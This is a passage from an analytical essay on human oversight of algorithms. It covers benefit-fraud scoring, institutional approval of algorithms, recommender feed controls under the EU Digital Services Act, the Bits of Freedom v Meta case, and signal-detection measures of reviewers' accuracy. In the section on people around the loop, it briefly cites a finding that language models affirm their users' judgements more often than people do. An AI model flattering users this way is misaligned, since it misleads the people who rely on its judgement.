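*Humans Outside the Loop*, a law review article, proposes moving legal liability from the person in the loop to people outside it, because current law makes it hard for injured people to recover damages from the companies that create AI products. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) warns lawmakers against scapegoating reviewers for failures outside their control. Green would still hold staff accountable, judging them by what the agency could reasonably have expected of them. This seems right, since a reviewer who throws away a claimant's letter is at fault even in a badly run office.

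### Justify the tool, then ask the public

Green's alternative has two stages, and an agency would have to complete both before using an algorithm in a high-stakes decision.

In the first stage, the agency writes a report explaining why the algorithm belongs in the decision at all. Some uses would be off limits however good the software is. For the rest, the answer depends on how much the decision requires individual discretion and how trustworthy the algorithm is, which means how well it has performed in rigorous and open tests, relative to the stakes:

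| | Little need for discretion | Great need for discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Less trustworthy algorithm | People decide, with the algorithm's help only if research shows a benefit | People decide alone |
| More trustworthy algorithm | The algorithm decides, alone or nearly so | People decide, with the algorithm's help only if research shows a benefit |

At the invented benefit agency, choosing which claims to check first mostly requires prediction, so the agency might rely on a well-tested score alone. But stopping someone's income may require an official to weigh hardship, illness or a misunderstanding against the chance of fraud, so Green would leave that decision to people by default.

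If the agency wants people and the algorithm to work together, it must also show that the combination works. Developers would first run quick experiments with members of the public to find problems and try out solutions, then test the staff who would use the tool. After launch, the agency would keep monitoring, for example by checking whether overrides differ by race. Green found no policy that required testing the combination in advance.

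Suppose investigators judge 200 settled claims. They get 120 right without the tool's score and 138 right with it, while the score alone gets 142 right. The tool has improved the investigators' decisions, but their overrides have made the tool's results slightly worse. The agency could not honestly present the investigators as a safeguard against the tool's errors, though it might still want them to hear what claimants have to say.

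In the second stage, the agency publishes the report, and the public or an elected body decides whether to approve it. Green's local model is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments need the council's approval before they use surveillance technology. The council discusses each department's report at an open meeting and then votes. For state and federal agencies, he would adapt the American procedure for making regulations. Under that procedure, an agency publishes a proposal, takes comments and explains how its final rule responds to them, and courts can check whether it did. This puts the burden of proof on the agency, and a promise that someone will review the outputs is not enough without evidence.

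### Designing for overseers who may fail

Laux, before his work with Baum on the position of the human in the loop, asked how to organise oversight if its designers assume that the overseers may be incompetent or have bad incentives. He borrowed an idea from the sociologist Piotr Sztompka, who argued that democracies earn trust by building distrust into their institutions. Voters can afford to trust a government partly because they can remove it. Laux calls the equivalent for human oversight "institutionalised distrust", and proposes six principles:

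- Justification: the agency shows that its overseers can do the job, preferably by testing them.
- Periodic mandates: outside auditors rotate, so that none has to please the agency to win the next contract.
- Collective decisions: several people decide together, which limits the damage one of them can do.
- Limited powers: no oversight body controls everything, and others can check it.
- Accountability: people affected by a decision can appeal or go to court.
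- Transparency: the agency discloses how oversight works and how well it performed in tests.

Some of these principles conflict. For example, an auditor who leaves after two years takes her knowledge of the system with her. Laux also expects the principles to improve overseers' incentives more than their competence, and his discussion of group decisions shows why. If each reviewer judges 70% of cases correctly and their mistakes are independent, a majority of three is right in 78% of cases. Two reviewers disagree in 42% of cases. If they settle those by coin toss, they are right 70% of the time overall, no better than one reviewer alone. The AI Act's two-person rule for face matches treats any disagreement as a rejection, so it will also block some correct matches.

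This approach keeps case reviewers and applies the same suspicion to the people who audit them. Green's proposal needs similar scrutiny of those who approve algorithms, because a city council can be as ill-informed or compromised as any reviewer. Laux also warns that the test results Green demands as evidence may look more conclusive than they are, because people can agree that fewer deaths are better but disagree about what a fair benefit decision is.

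### Nine jobs for a human in the loop

Crootof and her co-authors take no side on whether people or algorithms should decide. They think regulators make an earlier mistake, which they call the MABA-MABA trap, after old lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". A regulator sees that an algorithm is inflexible, knows that people are flexible, and adds a person. But the combination has problems of its own, such as a hurried reviewer who may lose her flexibility and still slow down the algorithm.

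To avoid the trap, regulators would first have to say what the person is for. Correcting errors, protecting dignity and securing accountability are only three of the nine roles that Crootof's group lists. The last column below is an inference from their definitions, and asks whether the benefit agency could fill each role without anyone reviewing every case:

| Role | Example at the agency | Possible without case reviewers? |
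|---|---|---|
| Corrective | Notice a duplicated address | Partly, since audits find patterns but miss single mistakes |
| Resilience | Stop all suspensions after a software fault | Yes, with staff on call |
| Justificatory | Give the claimant reasons | Partly, by publishing the rules |
| Dignitary | Listen to her before deciding | No |
| Accountability | Answer to a court | Yes, through the head of the agency |
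| Stand-in | Show that human values had a place in the decision | Partly, through public approval |
| Friction | Slow the process down | Yes, with a compulsory delay |
| "Warm body" | Keep investigators in work | Only if they get other work |
| Interface | Help claimants deal with the system | Yes, with advisers who do not decide |

Institutions could therefore take over much of the case reviewer's work, but not all of it. The reviewer's role in justifying decisions lends some support to Green's worry about false comfort. Crootof's group cites a study in which people found legal decisions less legitimate the more AI was involved. They conclude that adding a person could make a decision look more legitimate even if the reasons that person gives are inaccurate. They recommend regulating the human and the machine as one system, as governments already do for railways, nuclear reactors and medical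 devices.

### People around the loop

Banks (2026), in *Humans-around-the-loop*, shifts the focus from the reviewer and the screen to the people around them. Research on oversight usually treats expertise as something a professional has and applies to an algorithm's output. Banks draws on work by Pakarinen and Huising, who found that expertise in radiology, policing, financial trading and law arises through interactions with other people. If they are right, the ability to oversee an algorithm also arises through such interactions.

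Banks names three relationships that matter. The first is among professionals, who learn from one another. An investigator puzzled by a high score may work out what is wrong by asking a colleague, but a score that looks precise may discourage her from doing so. Professionals also need contact with developers, who can change the formula if investigators tell them about mistaken flags in a flooded town. The third relationship is with the people the decisions affect, who often know what the record has left out.

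If good oversight depends on colleagues, developers and claimants, as the theory holds, then the experiments in Green's evidence that have isolated participants judge scores on a screen leave out most of what makes it work. Poor results would show only that isolated reviewers fail, which Banks would expect. The same objection applies to the laboratory tests Green proposes.

Banks doesn't test her argument. She cites a finding that leading language models affirmed their users' judgements 49% more often than people did, but that finding is about chatbots, and a fraud score doesn't change to match its user's opinion. Close colleagues can also share a mistake. If everyone in the office believes that people who move often are cheats, talking to each other will make them more confident.

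The law could do more to support such relationships. *Automation bias in the AI Act* criticises the Act for focusing on providers without adequately addressing how design and context cause automation bias. For instance, an investigator who has to work alone has no colleague to question a score with.

### The case for keeping reviewers

An institutional review with two rounds of experiments, a report and a public hearing could easily take a year. During that time the agency continues to use its old methods, which may be worse than the algorithm. Green replies, correctly, that governments can reject an algorithm and still reform in other ways, but those reforms also take time.

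Institutional review can also become a formality. The agency writes the report, chooses the experiments and knows far more than the councillors who vote on it. After many reports, councillors may start approving them without reading them, as a tired investigator might do with case files. Green's warning about false security would then apply to his own proposal, perhaps more strongly, because a public vote protects against blame better than a junior official's signature does. This concern has not been tested, but concerns about human review were also untested at first.

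A more basic problem is that a council approves rules in advance, and some cases don't fit any rule. Crootof's group gives the example of software that estimates the risk of a treatment on the assumption that blood transfusions are available. The estimate is wrong for a Jehovah's Witness who refuses transfusions, and a doctor who knows the patient can see this at once. The systemic oversight in the Dagstuhl framework would detect such a problem only if it recurred.

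Green would leave decisions that obviously need discretion to people, but some that look routine need it too. No one can know beforehand which of 3,000 ordinary claims will turn out to be unusual, so an agency that automates them needs some way for a person to step in. It could let claimants appeal, but Green himself objects that appeals put the burden on people who have already been harmed. His proposal needs case review for these claimants more than he acknowledges.

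Some people would want a human decision even if the rules covered every case. An essay on Jotwell, a site where legal scholars review one another's work, argues that courts and agencies owe people a chance to plead before someone who can understand what losing a benefit means. It cites *Morgan v. United States*, in which the US Supreme Court held that the person who hears a case must also decide it. On this view, people don't get a hearing if an official only records what they say and an algorithm makes the decision.

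Poor average results also leave open whether well-designed review would work. For example, ten benefit offices might review flagged claims in two ways. In eight, reviewers see only the score, and their overrides lose three correct decisions per 100 flags. In the other two, reviewers phone every claimant and gain seven. The average across the offices is a loss of one, but that is not a good reason to end the phone calls. Green accepts that how much review can improve is an open empirical question, and mentions some promising methods, such as asking reviewers for a preliminary judgement before showing them the algorithm's. He doubts these will be enough, partly because checking a prediction can be harder than making one and partly because training reduces automation bias without eliminating it.

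### What each side could accept as proof

Green presumes that review does not work until an agency shows that its own staff can oversee its own tool and that decisions improve as a result. A trial comparing staff alone, the algorithm alone and the two together would meet this standard if the agency kept checking after launch. To satisfy Banks as well, the trial would have to take place in working offices, where reviewers can talk to colleagues and contact claimants.

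Defenders of case review should specify in advance the design they are defending, including how much time reviewers have per file, what information they can get and whether they can override the algorithm. Otherwise defenders can blame every failure on bad design. If reviewers with half an hour per file, a telephone and real authority still made the algorithm's decisions worse, that would be strong evidence against the argument that reviewers correct its errors.

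Institutional oversight needs a comparable test. A state could introduce Green's procedure in randomly chosen counties first, then compare how many people wrongly lost benefits there and in the remaining counties. The share of proposals that councils reject would be a poor measure, because agencies might withdraw weak proposals before the vote. Testing Elish's claim would instead require records of who was punished after each failure and who could have prevented it.

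Experiments would not settle whether a claimant is owed a hearing or whether police should scan faces at all. Someone could accept all of Green's evidence about reviewers and still want a person to decide the claimant's case. Someone could also want police face-scanning software banned even if they accept that reviewers work well.

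## Human control of recommender systems

A benefit agency can choose between case reviewers and institutional oversight because an official could decide each claim by hand. Nobody could assemble a video app's feeds by hand, so the app has no equivalent of that official. The people who might control the app are its users and the company that sets the ranking's goal.

### Why output review suits a feed badly

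If a million people each scrolled through 200 videos a day, checking every recommendation for five seconds would take about 35,000 reviewers working eight-hour days. TikTok alone has more than a billion monthly users.

A company could save work by checking each video once, instead of every time its app recommends it. This is content moderation, which can catch videos that nobody should see. But many bad recommendations are of acceptable videos. A dieting video may be harmless to most viewers but dangerous to someone recovering from an eating disorder. A reviewer who knows nothing about that viewer cannot tell that showing her the video is a mistake.

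A viewer knows herself better than a judge knows a defendant, but she can only review a video by watching it, and by then it has had its effect. Her reaction also affects the next ranking, whereas a judge who disagrees with one defendant's risk score does not usually alter the next defendant's. Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, ran into this problem when they audited TikTok. Watching videos on a topic brought more of them and skipping brought fewer, so scrolling through a feed to measure it also changed it. The researchers eventually found a part of the app's software that would list the next 200 videos without recording a view, but ordinary users don't have that option.

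### How a feed learns from its user

Rakova and Chowdhury (2019), in *Human self-determination within algorithmic sociotechnical systems*, analysed this exchange using a model by Jiang and colleagues. The model follows one user through repeated rounds:

1. The recommender, in its current state *θ*ₜ, picks a list of items *a*ₜ from the catalogue.
2. The user, whose interests at that moment are *μ*ₜ, responds with clicks *c*ₜ.
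3. The service updates the recommender to *θ*ₜ₊₁, using both the list and the clicks.
4. The user's interests may change too. Her next interests *μ*ₜ₊₁ can depend on her old ones, on what she has just seen and on what she clicked.

This loop can narrow a feed even if the viewer's tastes stay the same. Suppose a feed is half cooking and half news, and a viewer clicks on 60% of the cooking items and 40% of the news items. Each night the service divides the next day's feed in proportion to her clicks that day. Cooking takes up 60% of the feed on the second day, 69% on the third, 77% on the fourth and 98% by the eleventh, although she still likes news two-thirds as much as cooking. If each cooking item also made her like cooking a little more, as the fourth step allows, the feed would narrow even faster.

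Jiang and colleagues looked at slowing this down by making the recommender less accurate, adding random items, or letting the pool of candidates grow. These remedies have drawbacks, since random items will often bore the viewer. In the example, though, reserving ten of every hundred slots for news would be enough to keep it from disappearing.

### User or model as supervisor

Rakova and Chowdhury then asked who is in charge of this loop. They took Sheridan's model of supervisory control and found that they could fit it to a recommender in two ways:

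| Part of the model | The user supervises | The recommender supervises |
|---|---|---|
| What the supervisor reads | The recommended items | The user's clicks and ratings |
| How the supervisor acts | Clicks and ratings | The recommended items |
| What the supervisor directs | The recommender | The user's interests |

Companies would probably prefer the user-as-supervisor description, because it makes the app a tool that people steer with their clicks. The other description treats the viewer's behaviour as something the system measures and adjusts, like the temperature in a chemical plant. Rakova and Chowdhury conclude that both descriptions represent the loop adequately.

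This result shows only that a diagram of who influences whom cannot settle who is in control. It doesn't prove that recommenders control people. Sheridan's supervisor also has to plan. A viewer who opens an app on the bus rarely has a plan that the software could follow, and the recommender's only purpose is the target its developers gave it. By that standard, the company is the best candidate for supervisor, but it appears in neither version. A user comes closer to the role if she can set a goal, such as seeing no more gambling videos, and the system follows it.

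### The barrier to exit

How hard must a user work before the system recognises that her tastes have changed? Rakova and Chowdhury call this effort the barrier to exit. They proposed a way to estimate it from MovieLens, a film recommendation site where users give ratings of up to five stars and tags describe how relevant each film is to categories such as "horror" or "satire". The calculation goes like this:

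1. For each period, multiply each film's rating by its relevance to a category, and add up the results. A four-star rating for a film with a horror relevance of 0.9 adds 3.6 to that period's horror total, *c*.
2. Set an upper and a lower threshold from recent periods, at two standard deviations above and below the mean, and average each threshold across all categories.
3. Find a period *x* in which the total was above the upper threshold, and a later period *y* in which it had dropped below the lower one.
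4. Add up the totals from *x* to *y*. This sum is the barrier to exit for that change of taste:

BtE = *c*ₓ + … + *c*ᵧ

A category's barrier is the average of all such sums, and the system's barrier is the average across categories. With the thresholds still at 20 and 4, a user whose monthly horror totals are 22, 15, 12, 9 and 3 has a barrier of 61, while one whose totals are 22, 8 and 3 has a barrier of 33. Rakova and Chowdhury interpret this to mean that the system let the second user change more easily. They suggest that a service could show people their scores and let them adjust the thresholds.

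But the second user may have suddenly lost interest in horror. Rakova and Chowdhury had people's ratings but not the lists that MovieLens recommended to them, so their calculation doesn't reflect what the system did. The formula also counts low ratings as interest. Five one-star ratings for horror films add as much as one five-star rating, so a user who rates horror films low to stop seeing them raises her own barrier.

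Rakova and Chowdhury acknowledge that a full measurement would have to compare counterfactual worlds, and that their score is meant for individual users and does not generalise easily across them. Their formula is weaker than the question behind it, which requires comparing two users with identical histories, only one of whom changes her mind. Kaplan's group later found a way to create such pairs.

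### Where people can step in

Control over a feed is possible at several places, which differ in who acts and how much they can change:

| Place | Who acts | Example | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback on an item | The user | Pressing "Not interested" on a video | The company decides how widely one click applies |
| Settings | The user | Blocking videos that contain a keyword | Only covers what the user can name |
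| Choice of ranking system | The user | Switching to a chronological feed | The user cannot change how either feed ranks |
| The objective | The company | Ranking by something other than minutes watched | Users have no direct say |
| Outside audit | Researchers and regulators | Running test accounts | Researchers can find a fault but not fix it |

Companies have recently introduced more ambitious settings. In December 2025, Instagram added "Your Algorithm" for its short videos. It lists topics that the software has inferred a user likes and lets her ask for more or less of each. This is closer to a supervisor's display, because she can correct a wrong inference directly instead of skipping videos in the hope that the recommendations change. The independent audits of TikTok and YouTube discussed below tested older buttons, so they don't show whether such requests work or have lasting effects.

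Changing a recommender's objective has a broader effect than any button a user can press. In *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems*, Stray, Halevy and colleagues (2022) asked how designers could make this change. They included employees of Meta, Google and Spotify as well as academics and campaigners. They argued that removing harmful items is not enough, because a recommender must optimise something. A company that stops ranking by engagement has to choose another objective.

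Suppose a service ranks items by expected viewing time. At midnight, another episode of a series has a 40% chance of a click and an expected 30 minutes of viewing if clicked, so it scores 12. A language lesson has a 20% chance and 10 minutes, so it scores 2. The company surveys viewers the next morning and finds that 10% are glad they watched the episode and 90% are glad they took the lesson. If it multiplies each score by that share, the episode scores 1.2 and the lesson 1.8, so the lesson ranks first. This changes everyone's feed without any user pressing anything. In the terms of meaningful human control, the ranking now tracks a reason it previously did not, namely whether viewers are glad afterward.

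Someone still had to decide to measure whether users were glad the next morning. Stray and colleagues collected candidate values from earlier lists and consulted about 40 members of the Partnership on AI, a non-profit group of companies, academics and civil society organisations. They do not claim that their list is universal, and they stress that values conflict. For example, free expression can make other users feel unsafe. Content that satisfies people tonight may benefit them less over a year than something more informative, and a feed that suits every individual may still be bad for society. They also include the values of people who don't use a service, who can't express them through user controls such as a "Not interested" button.

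### What the Digital Services Act requires

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) regulates recommender systems at several of these places:

- *Article 27* applies to online platforms in general, apart from small firms. A platform must explain in plain language the main criteria behind its recommendations and any options for changing them. If it offers more than one ranking, users must be able to switch at any time, directly from the part of the interface where the ranking appears.
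- *Article 38* applies only to very large platforms and search engines, which have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Each of their recommender systems must have at least one option that does not use profiling.
- *Article 35* requires the same large companies to reduce the serious risks that their services create, for example to elections, children or mental health. They may have to test and change their recommender systems to do so.

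Articles 27 and 38 of the DSA give users a choice, which helps only if they notice it and use it. Article 35 can also protect people who never change their settings. The DSA requires yearly independent audits of the large services as well. None of these provisions requires anyone to review individual recommendations, which makes the DSA quite different from the GDPR's rules on automated decisions.

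The weak point of Article 38 is that it sets few requirements for how good the alternative has to be. A chronological feed is the obvious way to comply, but it favours whoever posts most. If someone follows a news outlet that posts 40 times a day and 49 friends who each post once a week, the outlet would fill about 85% of the feed.

### Bits of Freedom v Meta

Facebook and Instagram already had a chronological feed when the Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom sued their owner, Meta, in 2025. The group complained that the option was hard to find and didn't last. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, closing either app returned users to the profiled feed. Bits of Freedom (2025) reported that users who chose the chronological feed also lost direct access to features such as direct messages.

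Bits of Freedom and other European groups had first complained to the Irish regulator in April 2025. When talks with Meta failed, Bits of Freedom asked the Amsterdam District Court for an urgent order, because the Netherlands was about to hold a parliamentary election on 29 October. The judge ruled largely in its favour on 2 October 2025. The reasoning on the disappearing choice was roughly as follows:

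1. A user has to take a deliberate step to select the feed without profiling.
2. Moving to another part of the app, or closing it, is not a deliberate step to undo that selection.
3. An app that resets the feed anyway makes people choose again and again, which causes "choice fatigue" and undermines their autonomy.
4. This is incompatible with Article 27, conflicts with the DSA's ban on manipulative design in Article 25 and defeats the purpose of Article 38.

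The judge gave Meta two weeks to make users' choices last and to make the option easy to reach on the main pages that lacked it. Each day of delay would cost Meta €100,000, up to €5 million.

Fabbri points out in *Ineffective by design* that Meta wanted any order to lapse after the election, which was less than four weeks away, but also said that the changes would take six to twelve months. Fabbri takes this as a sign that Meta did not intend to comply at all. Meta eventually made the changes in just over three months.

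Meta did not change its design in time for the election that had made the order urgent. On 28 October, the day before the vote, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal (2025) suspended enforcement of the order until the end of the year. Meta introduced the new design in the Netherlands on 6 January 2026, but about 4% of users were not due to get it until mid-March because the company was still looking for technical faults.

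One working day before the appeal hearing, Meta withdrew its objections to the finding that it had broken the DSA. It still disagreed but preferred to argue the point in full proceedings, so the appeal judges did not have to test the first judge's interpretation and dealt mainly with urgency and money. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal (2026) upheld the orders on 10 March and doubled the maximum penalty to €10 million. At €100,000 a day, Meta would have reached the original limit in 50 days, which was too soon for it to be much of an incentive. Bits of Freedom had asked for a maximum of €100 million.

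However, the court rejected the group's argument that a small downward arrow on Instagram's iPhone app was too obscure a way to reach the other feed, because it considered such arrows familiar enough. The court did not decide whether Meta may remove features from the alternative feed, because Bits of Freedom had not attached a claim to that complaint. This leaves a significant gap, because many people will probably switch back by themselves if a company must remember their choice but may make the chosen feed inconvenient.

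Meta maintains that the issue belongs with the European Commission, not national courts. Fabbri considers this argument legally unsound because private lawsuits are one way to enforce the DSA. The Dutch government told the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, that the judge had interpreted existing European rules, not created a stricter national one. However, the orders cover only the Netherlands, which Bits of Freedom (2026) regretted.

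In May 2026 Bits of Freedom announced that Meta had taken the case to the Dutch Supreme Court, which checks whether lower courts applied the law correctly and does not reopen the facts. The case was still pending in late August, according to Bits of Freedom's *Vanaf nu is de keuze aan jou, niet aan Meta* (2026). If Meta wins, it may be able to bring back the old design. A ruling for Bits of Freedom could influence how the same articles are interpreted in other EU countries.

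By then the group thought that Meta was following all the orders, though the two sides were still discussing whether it had done so on time. Reaching that conclusion had taken months of testing, because it is hard for outsiders to check even something as simple as whether a menu exists. Meta was introducing the changes in stages and often showed different users different versions of the same screen to see which worked best. A tester who found the old design could therefore be seeing a delay, an experiment, a bug or a breach of the order.

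The case gave Dutch users a lasting choice between two feeds but no new influence over the profiled one. Someone who wants personalised recommendations without one particular topic still has to rely on buttons.

### How well the buttons work

Kaplan's group tested those buttons on TikTok with automated accounts that ran the real mobile app on simulated phones. To find out what a button does, the researchers needed accounts that had the same history but then behaved differently. They recorded the data that one account sent to TikTok as it watched and skipped videos, then replayed that data from new accounts. In a check, four of these clones received about as many cooking videos as the original account, and far more than accounts with no history.

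The main experiment covered cooking, fitness and sports betting. An account searched for one of these topics, watched 25 of the results and then went through 200 videos in its feed, watching everything on the topic to the end and skipping the rest. Of the 200 videos, 89 were on topic in the cooking and betting groups and 76 in the fitness group. Accounts that skipped everything got 17 cooking videos and 3 on each of the other topics.

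Next, the clones tried to undo this. In a preliminary test with cooking, pairs of clones behaved in three different ways for 200 videos each:

| What the clones did with cooking videos | Cooking videos as a share of the feed |
|---|---|
| Kept watching them | 30.5% |
| Skipped them | 16% |
| Watched them, then pressed "Not interested" | 4.75% |

The button removed about 84% of the cooking videos, leaving the feed close to that of an account with no history. The clones had watched each video before rejecting it, so the click affected the feed more than the viewing did. When the researchers ran the full experiment five times per topic, the button worked better than skipping by a statistically significant margin in 10 of the 15 runs. Both methods reduced the unwanted topic over time.

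The researchers then had some clones start watching the topic again while their twins continued to reject it. They counted a "relapse" if the clone that had gone back received significantly more videos on the topic than its twin:

| Topic | Relapses after skipping | Relapses after "Not interested" |
|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 5 of 5 runs | 2 of 5 |
| Fitness | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Sports betting | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

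The button gave more lasting protection, perhaps partly because an account that is rarely shown cooking videos has few chances to start watching them again. The same could explain why betting videos, which are rare on TikTok to begin with, came back less often.

The experiment shows that a user's earlier "Not interested" clicks do not stop TikTok from recommending a topic again if her behaviour changes. It can't establish that TikTok kept a record of the old interest and returned to it, as the word "relapse" suggests, because any account that starts watching cooking videos will get more of them. To test this, the researchers would have needed another account with no previous interest in cooking that started watching at the same moment.

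Real people are also less consistent than these accounts, which rejected a single topic through 200 videos and never developed a new interest. Kaplan and colleagues do not dismiss users who say the button fails, since a reduction can be statistically clear and still be smaller than they expected. Users also have to find the button, which TikTok places in the "Share" menu or behind a long press on the video.

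Earlier studies of YouTube had reached mixed conclusions. In 2022 Ricks and McCrosky of the Mozilla Foundation gave volunteers a browser extension that put a "Stop Recommending" button on every video. Each click pressed one of YouTube's own buttons in the background, which the researchers had randomly assigned to each volunteer. Of these buttons, "Don't recommend channel" led to recommendations least similar to the rejected videos. In surveys and interviews, participants generally described YouTube's controls as ineffective and said that getting results took sustained effort.

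*How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (Liu, Wu and Resnick, 2024) used automated accounts instead of volunteers, with data from August 2022. Each account watched 40 videos on one of four political or anti-religious topics, then repeated a single strategy to remove the topic. "Not interested" worked best this time, removing 88% of the unwanted recommendations from the homepage on average. None of the strategies significantly changed the recommendations beside a playing video, so a user who had cleared a topic from her homepage could still see it there when she watched something.

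The two studies differ on which button is best, and their methods may explain why. Mozilla's volunteers rejected videos on any subject and could go on watching similar ones, which resembles ordinary use but makes the effect of a click hard to isolate. Liu's automated accounts only rejected videos on one topic. In a survey by Liu and colleagues, users thought "Don't recommend channel" worked better than "Not interested", which contradicts the automated tests but fits Mozilla's results. The automated tests probably show what the buttons can achieve when used persistently, while Mozilla's study is a better guide to what people get from them. Both YouTube studies are several years old, and the companies can change how their buttons work at any time.

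### Whether user control is the right aim

The best argument for user control is that the alternatives give the decision to somebody else. A company that optimizes for its own idea of time well spent, instead of viewing time, is still choosing for its users, and many people would be even less happy for a government to choose. Users can tell that they are tired of gambling videos without a theory of human values. The Amsterdam judge treated the choice of a recommender system as fundamental to the freedom to gather information, which matters especially before an election.

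Controls only help people who use them. Liu's team surveyed 300 adult YouTube users in the United States and found that 44% did not know the "Not interested" button existed. Of those who did, 83% had used it to remove unwanted recommendations, and they rated its effectiveness 3.4 out of 5. This means a little under half of all respondents had used the button. The figures are self-reported, and pressing a button once is easier than pressing it for weeks. Stray's group lists "recommender controls that people use" among the field's open problems, and Fabbri asks whether Europeans will use the choices that the DSA gives them.

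Low use can result from poor design as well as lack of interest. A button inside a "Share" menu will get few clicks however much people want it, and users who had to reselect their feed every time they opened Instagram had good reason to give up. The Dutch ruling could help separate these explanations. If many more people stay with the chronological feed in the Netherlands than in Belgium, where the orders do not apply, the old design was keeping people from using a feed they wanted. However, the court did not order Meta to publish the figures needed for this comparison. The European Commission may learn more from research it put out to tender in August 2025, which is meant to model how often users change their recommendations or switch to a feed without profiling.

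Asking people whether they feel in control is not a good substitute for such data. Stray and colleagues cite research suggesting that placebo controls, which have no effect on the feed, may still make users more satisfied, and evidence that people can fail to notice large effects from controls that work. A company that measured its success by satisfaction could therefore keep placebo controls and remove effective ones.

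User controls can work as intended and still leave harm in place. A viewer who enjoys false claims about an election has no reason to reject them, and some of the harm falls on people who never see her feed. Other users may choose content that harms them. Stray's group asks whether a service that has inferred that a user has an eating disorder may, or even must, withhold dieting videos she says she wants. Showing her the videos could harm her, but withholding them requires the company to infer an illness and act on that inference without her agreement.

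For harms like these, Article 35 is a better tool than a menu of feed options. In July 2026 the Commission preliminarily found that Meta had not properly assessed the risks of its addictive design, including highly personalised recommendations that encourage compulsive scrolling. Someone scrolling on "autopilot", as the Commission put it, is poorly placed to supervise a recommender system. User control is better suited to differences of taste, such as how many cooking videos a feed shows, because there is no correct amount and regulators should not want to set one.

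The hardest cases arise when a person's wishes conflict over time. Suppose a man who is trying to stop gambling rejects every betting video for a month, then watches one late at night. If the system starts recommending betting videos again, it follows his latest choice but may undo a month of effort. If it keeps blocking them, it enforces a decision he may have reversed, which is the kind of barrier that Rakova and Chowdhury wanted to lower. A service could let him decide in advance, for example by blocking betting videos for a year with a two-day wait before he can lift the block. With only a "Not interested" button, he can't tell the system which of his choices should count.

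## Can reviewers tell which outputs are wrong?

A viewer who rejects a betting video can hardly be wrong, because she knows best what she wants to watch. But an investigator who rejects a fraud flag can easily be wrong about whether the claimant lied, and may clear a cheat while trying to protect an honest person. Most disputes about output review are about whether reviewers can reject wrong outputs without also rejecting too many right ones. Researchers can measure this ability, and their results are mostly discouraging.

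### Oversight as signal detection

Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, proposed studying overseers with signal detection theory, which psychologists use for tasks where someone has to notice a signal in a noisy background. Here the signal is an error in the system's output, either an inaccuracy or an unfair result. Every reviewed output then belongs in one of four boxes:

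| | Reviewer overrides | Reviewer accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Output is wrong | Hit | Miss |
| Output is right | False alarm | Correct acceptance |

The hit rate, *H*, is the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer overrides. The false-alarm rate, *F*, is the share of correct outputs that the reviewer overrides. A false alarm here is the reviewer's mistake, not the software's. If the software flags an honest claimant and the reviewer clears the claimant, that counts as a hit.

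Both rates depend on sensitivity, which is how well the reviewer can tell wrong outputs from right ones, and on response bias, which is how readily she reports an error on given evidence. Two investigators may be equally sensitive but differ in response bias. One has to write a report for every override, so she overrides only when she is sure and has few hits and few false alarms. The other's office was recently in the newspapers for suspending an innocent man's benefits, so she overrides at the first doubt and has many of both.

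The usual measure of sensitivity is *d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*), where *H* is the hit rate, *F* is the false-alarm rate, and *z* converts a proportion into standard deviations from the mean of a bell curve. A reviewer with a hit rate of 60% and a false-alarm rate of 10% has a *d′* of 0.25 − (−1.28), or about 1.5. A reviewer who overrides right and wrong outputs at the same rate has a *d′* of zero, however many errors she catches.

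According to Gaube and colleagues, a reviewer can detect an error only if the relevant information is available, she notices it, and she interprets it correctly. In the case of the claimant whose move a clerk entered twice, the file would have to show the date of each entry. The investigator would have to look at the dates and realise that two moves to one address on the same day are probably a typing mistake.

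Measuring whether reviewers can spot wrong outputs requires knowing which outputs were wrong. That is easy for a heart murmur, but Langer's group points out that anyone studying unfairness must first choose a standard of fairness. *Automation bias in the AI Act* explains why the law makes this difficult. A hiring tool might satisfy its provider's statistical test of fairness, while EU non-discrimination law has relied less on statistics than on context and judges' intuition. Without agreement on whether a ranking was fair, no one can tell whether a reviewer who accepted it was right or trusted the tool too much.

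### When review reduces errors

Suppose a system produces *N* yes-or-no outputs, and a share *e* of them are wrong. Because there are only two possible answers, overriding a wrong output corrects it, and overriding a right one introduces an error.

1. Without review there are *eN* errors.
2. The reviewer corrects *eHN* of them.
3. She also spoils (1 − *e*)*FN* outputs that were right.
4. Errors therefore fall only if *eH* > (1 − *e*)*F*, or in other words if *H*/*F* > (1 − *e*)/*e*.

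A reviewer can catch most of an algorithm's mistakes and still increase the total number of errors. Suppose 100 of 1,000 outputs are wrong, and she overrides 60% of the wrong ones and 10% of the right ones. She corrects 60 errors but creates 90, because there are nine times as many right outputs as wrong ones, and the total rises from 100 to 130.

At this error rate, her hit rate would have to be more than nine times her false-alarm rate for her overrides to reduce errors. The fraud flags at the invented benefit agency are easier to improve because 29 in every 100 are wrong, so the ratio only has to exceed about two and a half. If the system is wrong 1% of the time, the ratio has to exceed 99. At that error rate, a reviewer who overrides 1% of right outputs must catch more than 99% of the wrong ones, and one who overrides 2% of right outputs cannot reduce errors even if she catches every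 mistake. These ratios quantify Bainbridge's worry about asking people to check a machine that does the job better than they do.

The result also depends on response bias. Each of the reviewers below has the same sensitivity as the one above, but they differ in how readily they override. (The figures assume that the evidence of error follows bell curves of equal width for right and wrong outputs.)

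| Reviewer | *H* | *F* | Errors corrected | Errors created | Errors left, from 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 30% | 2% | 30 | 18 | 88 |
| Moderate | 60% | 10% | 60 | 90 | 130 |
| Suspicious | 84% | 30% | 84 | 270 | 286 |

Only the cautious reviewer helps, despite missing 70 of the 100 errors. A low override rate may therefore reflect good judgment, and an employer who responds to a scandal by telling staff to challenge the software more often could make decisions worse.

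On these assumptions, a reviewer with any sensitivity can reduce errors by overriding only when the evidence is strong enough. With a very accurate system, though, the reduction is small. If 1% of outputs are wrong, 100,000 outputs contain 1,000 errors, and a reviewer with a *d′* of 1.5 who chooses the best possible level of caution reduces that number by fewer than five.

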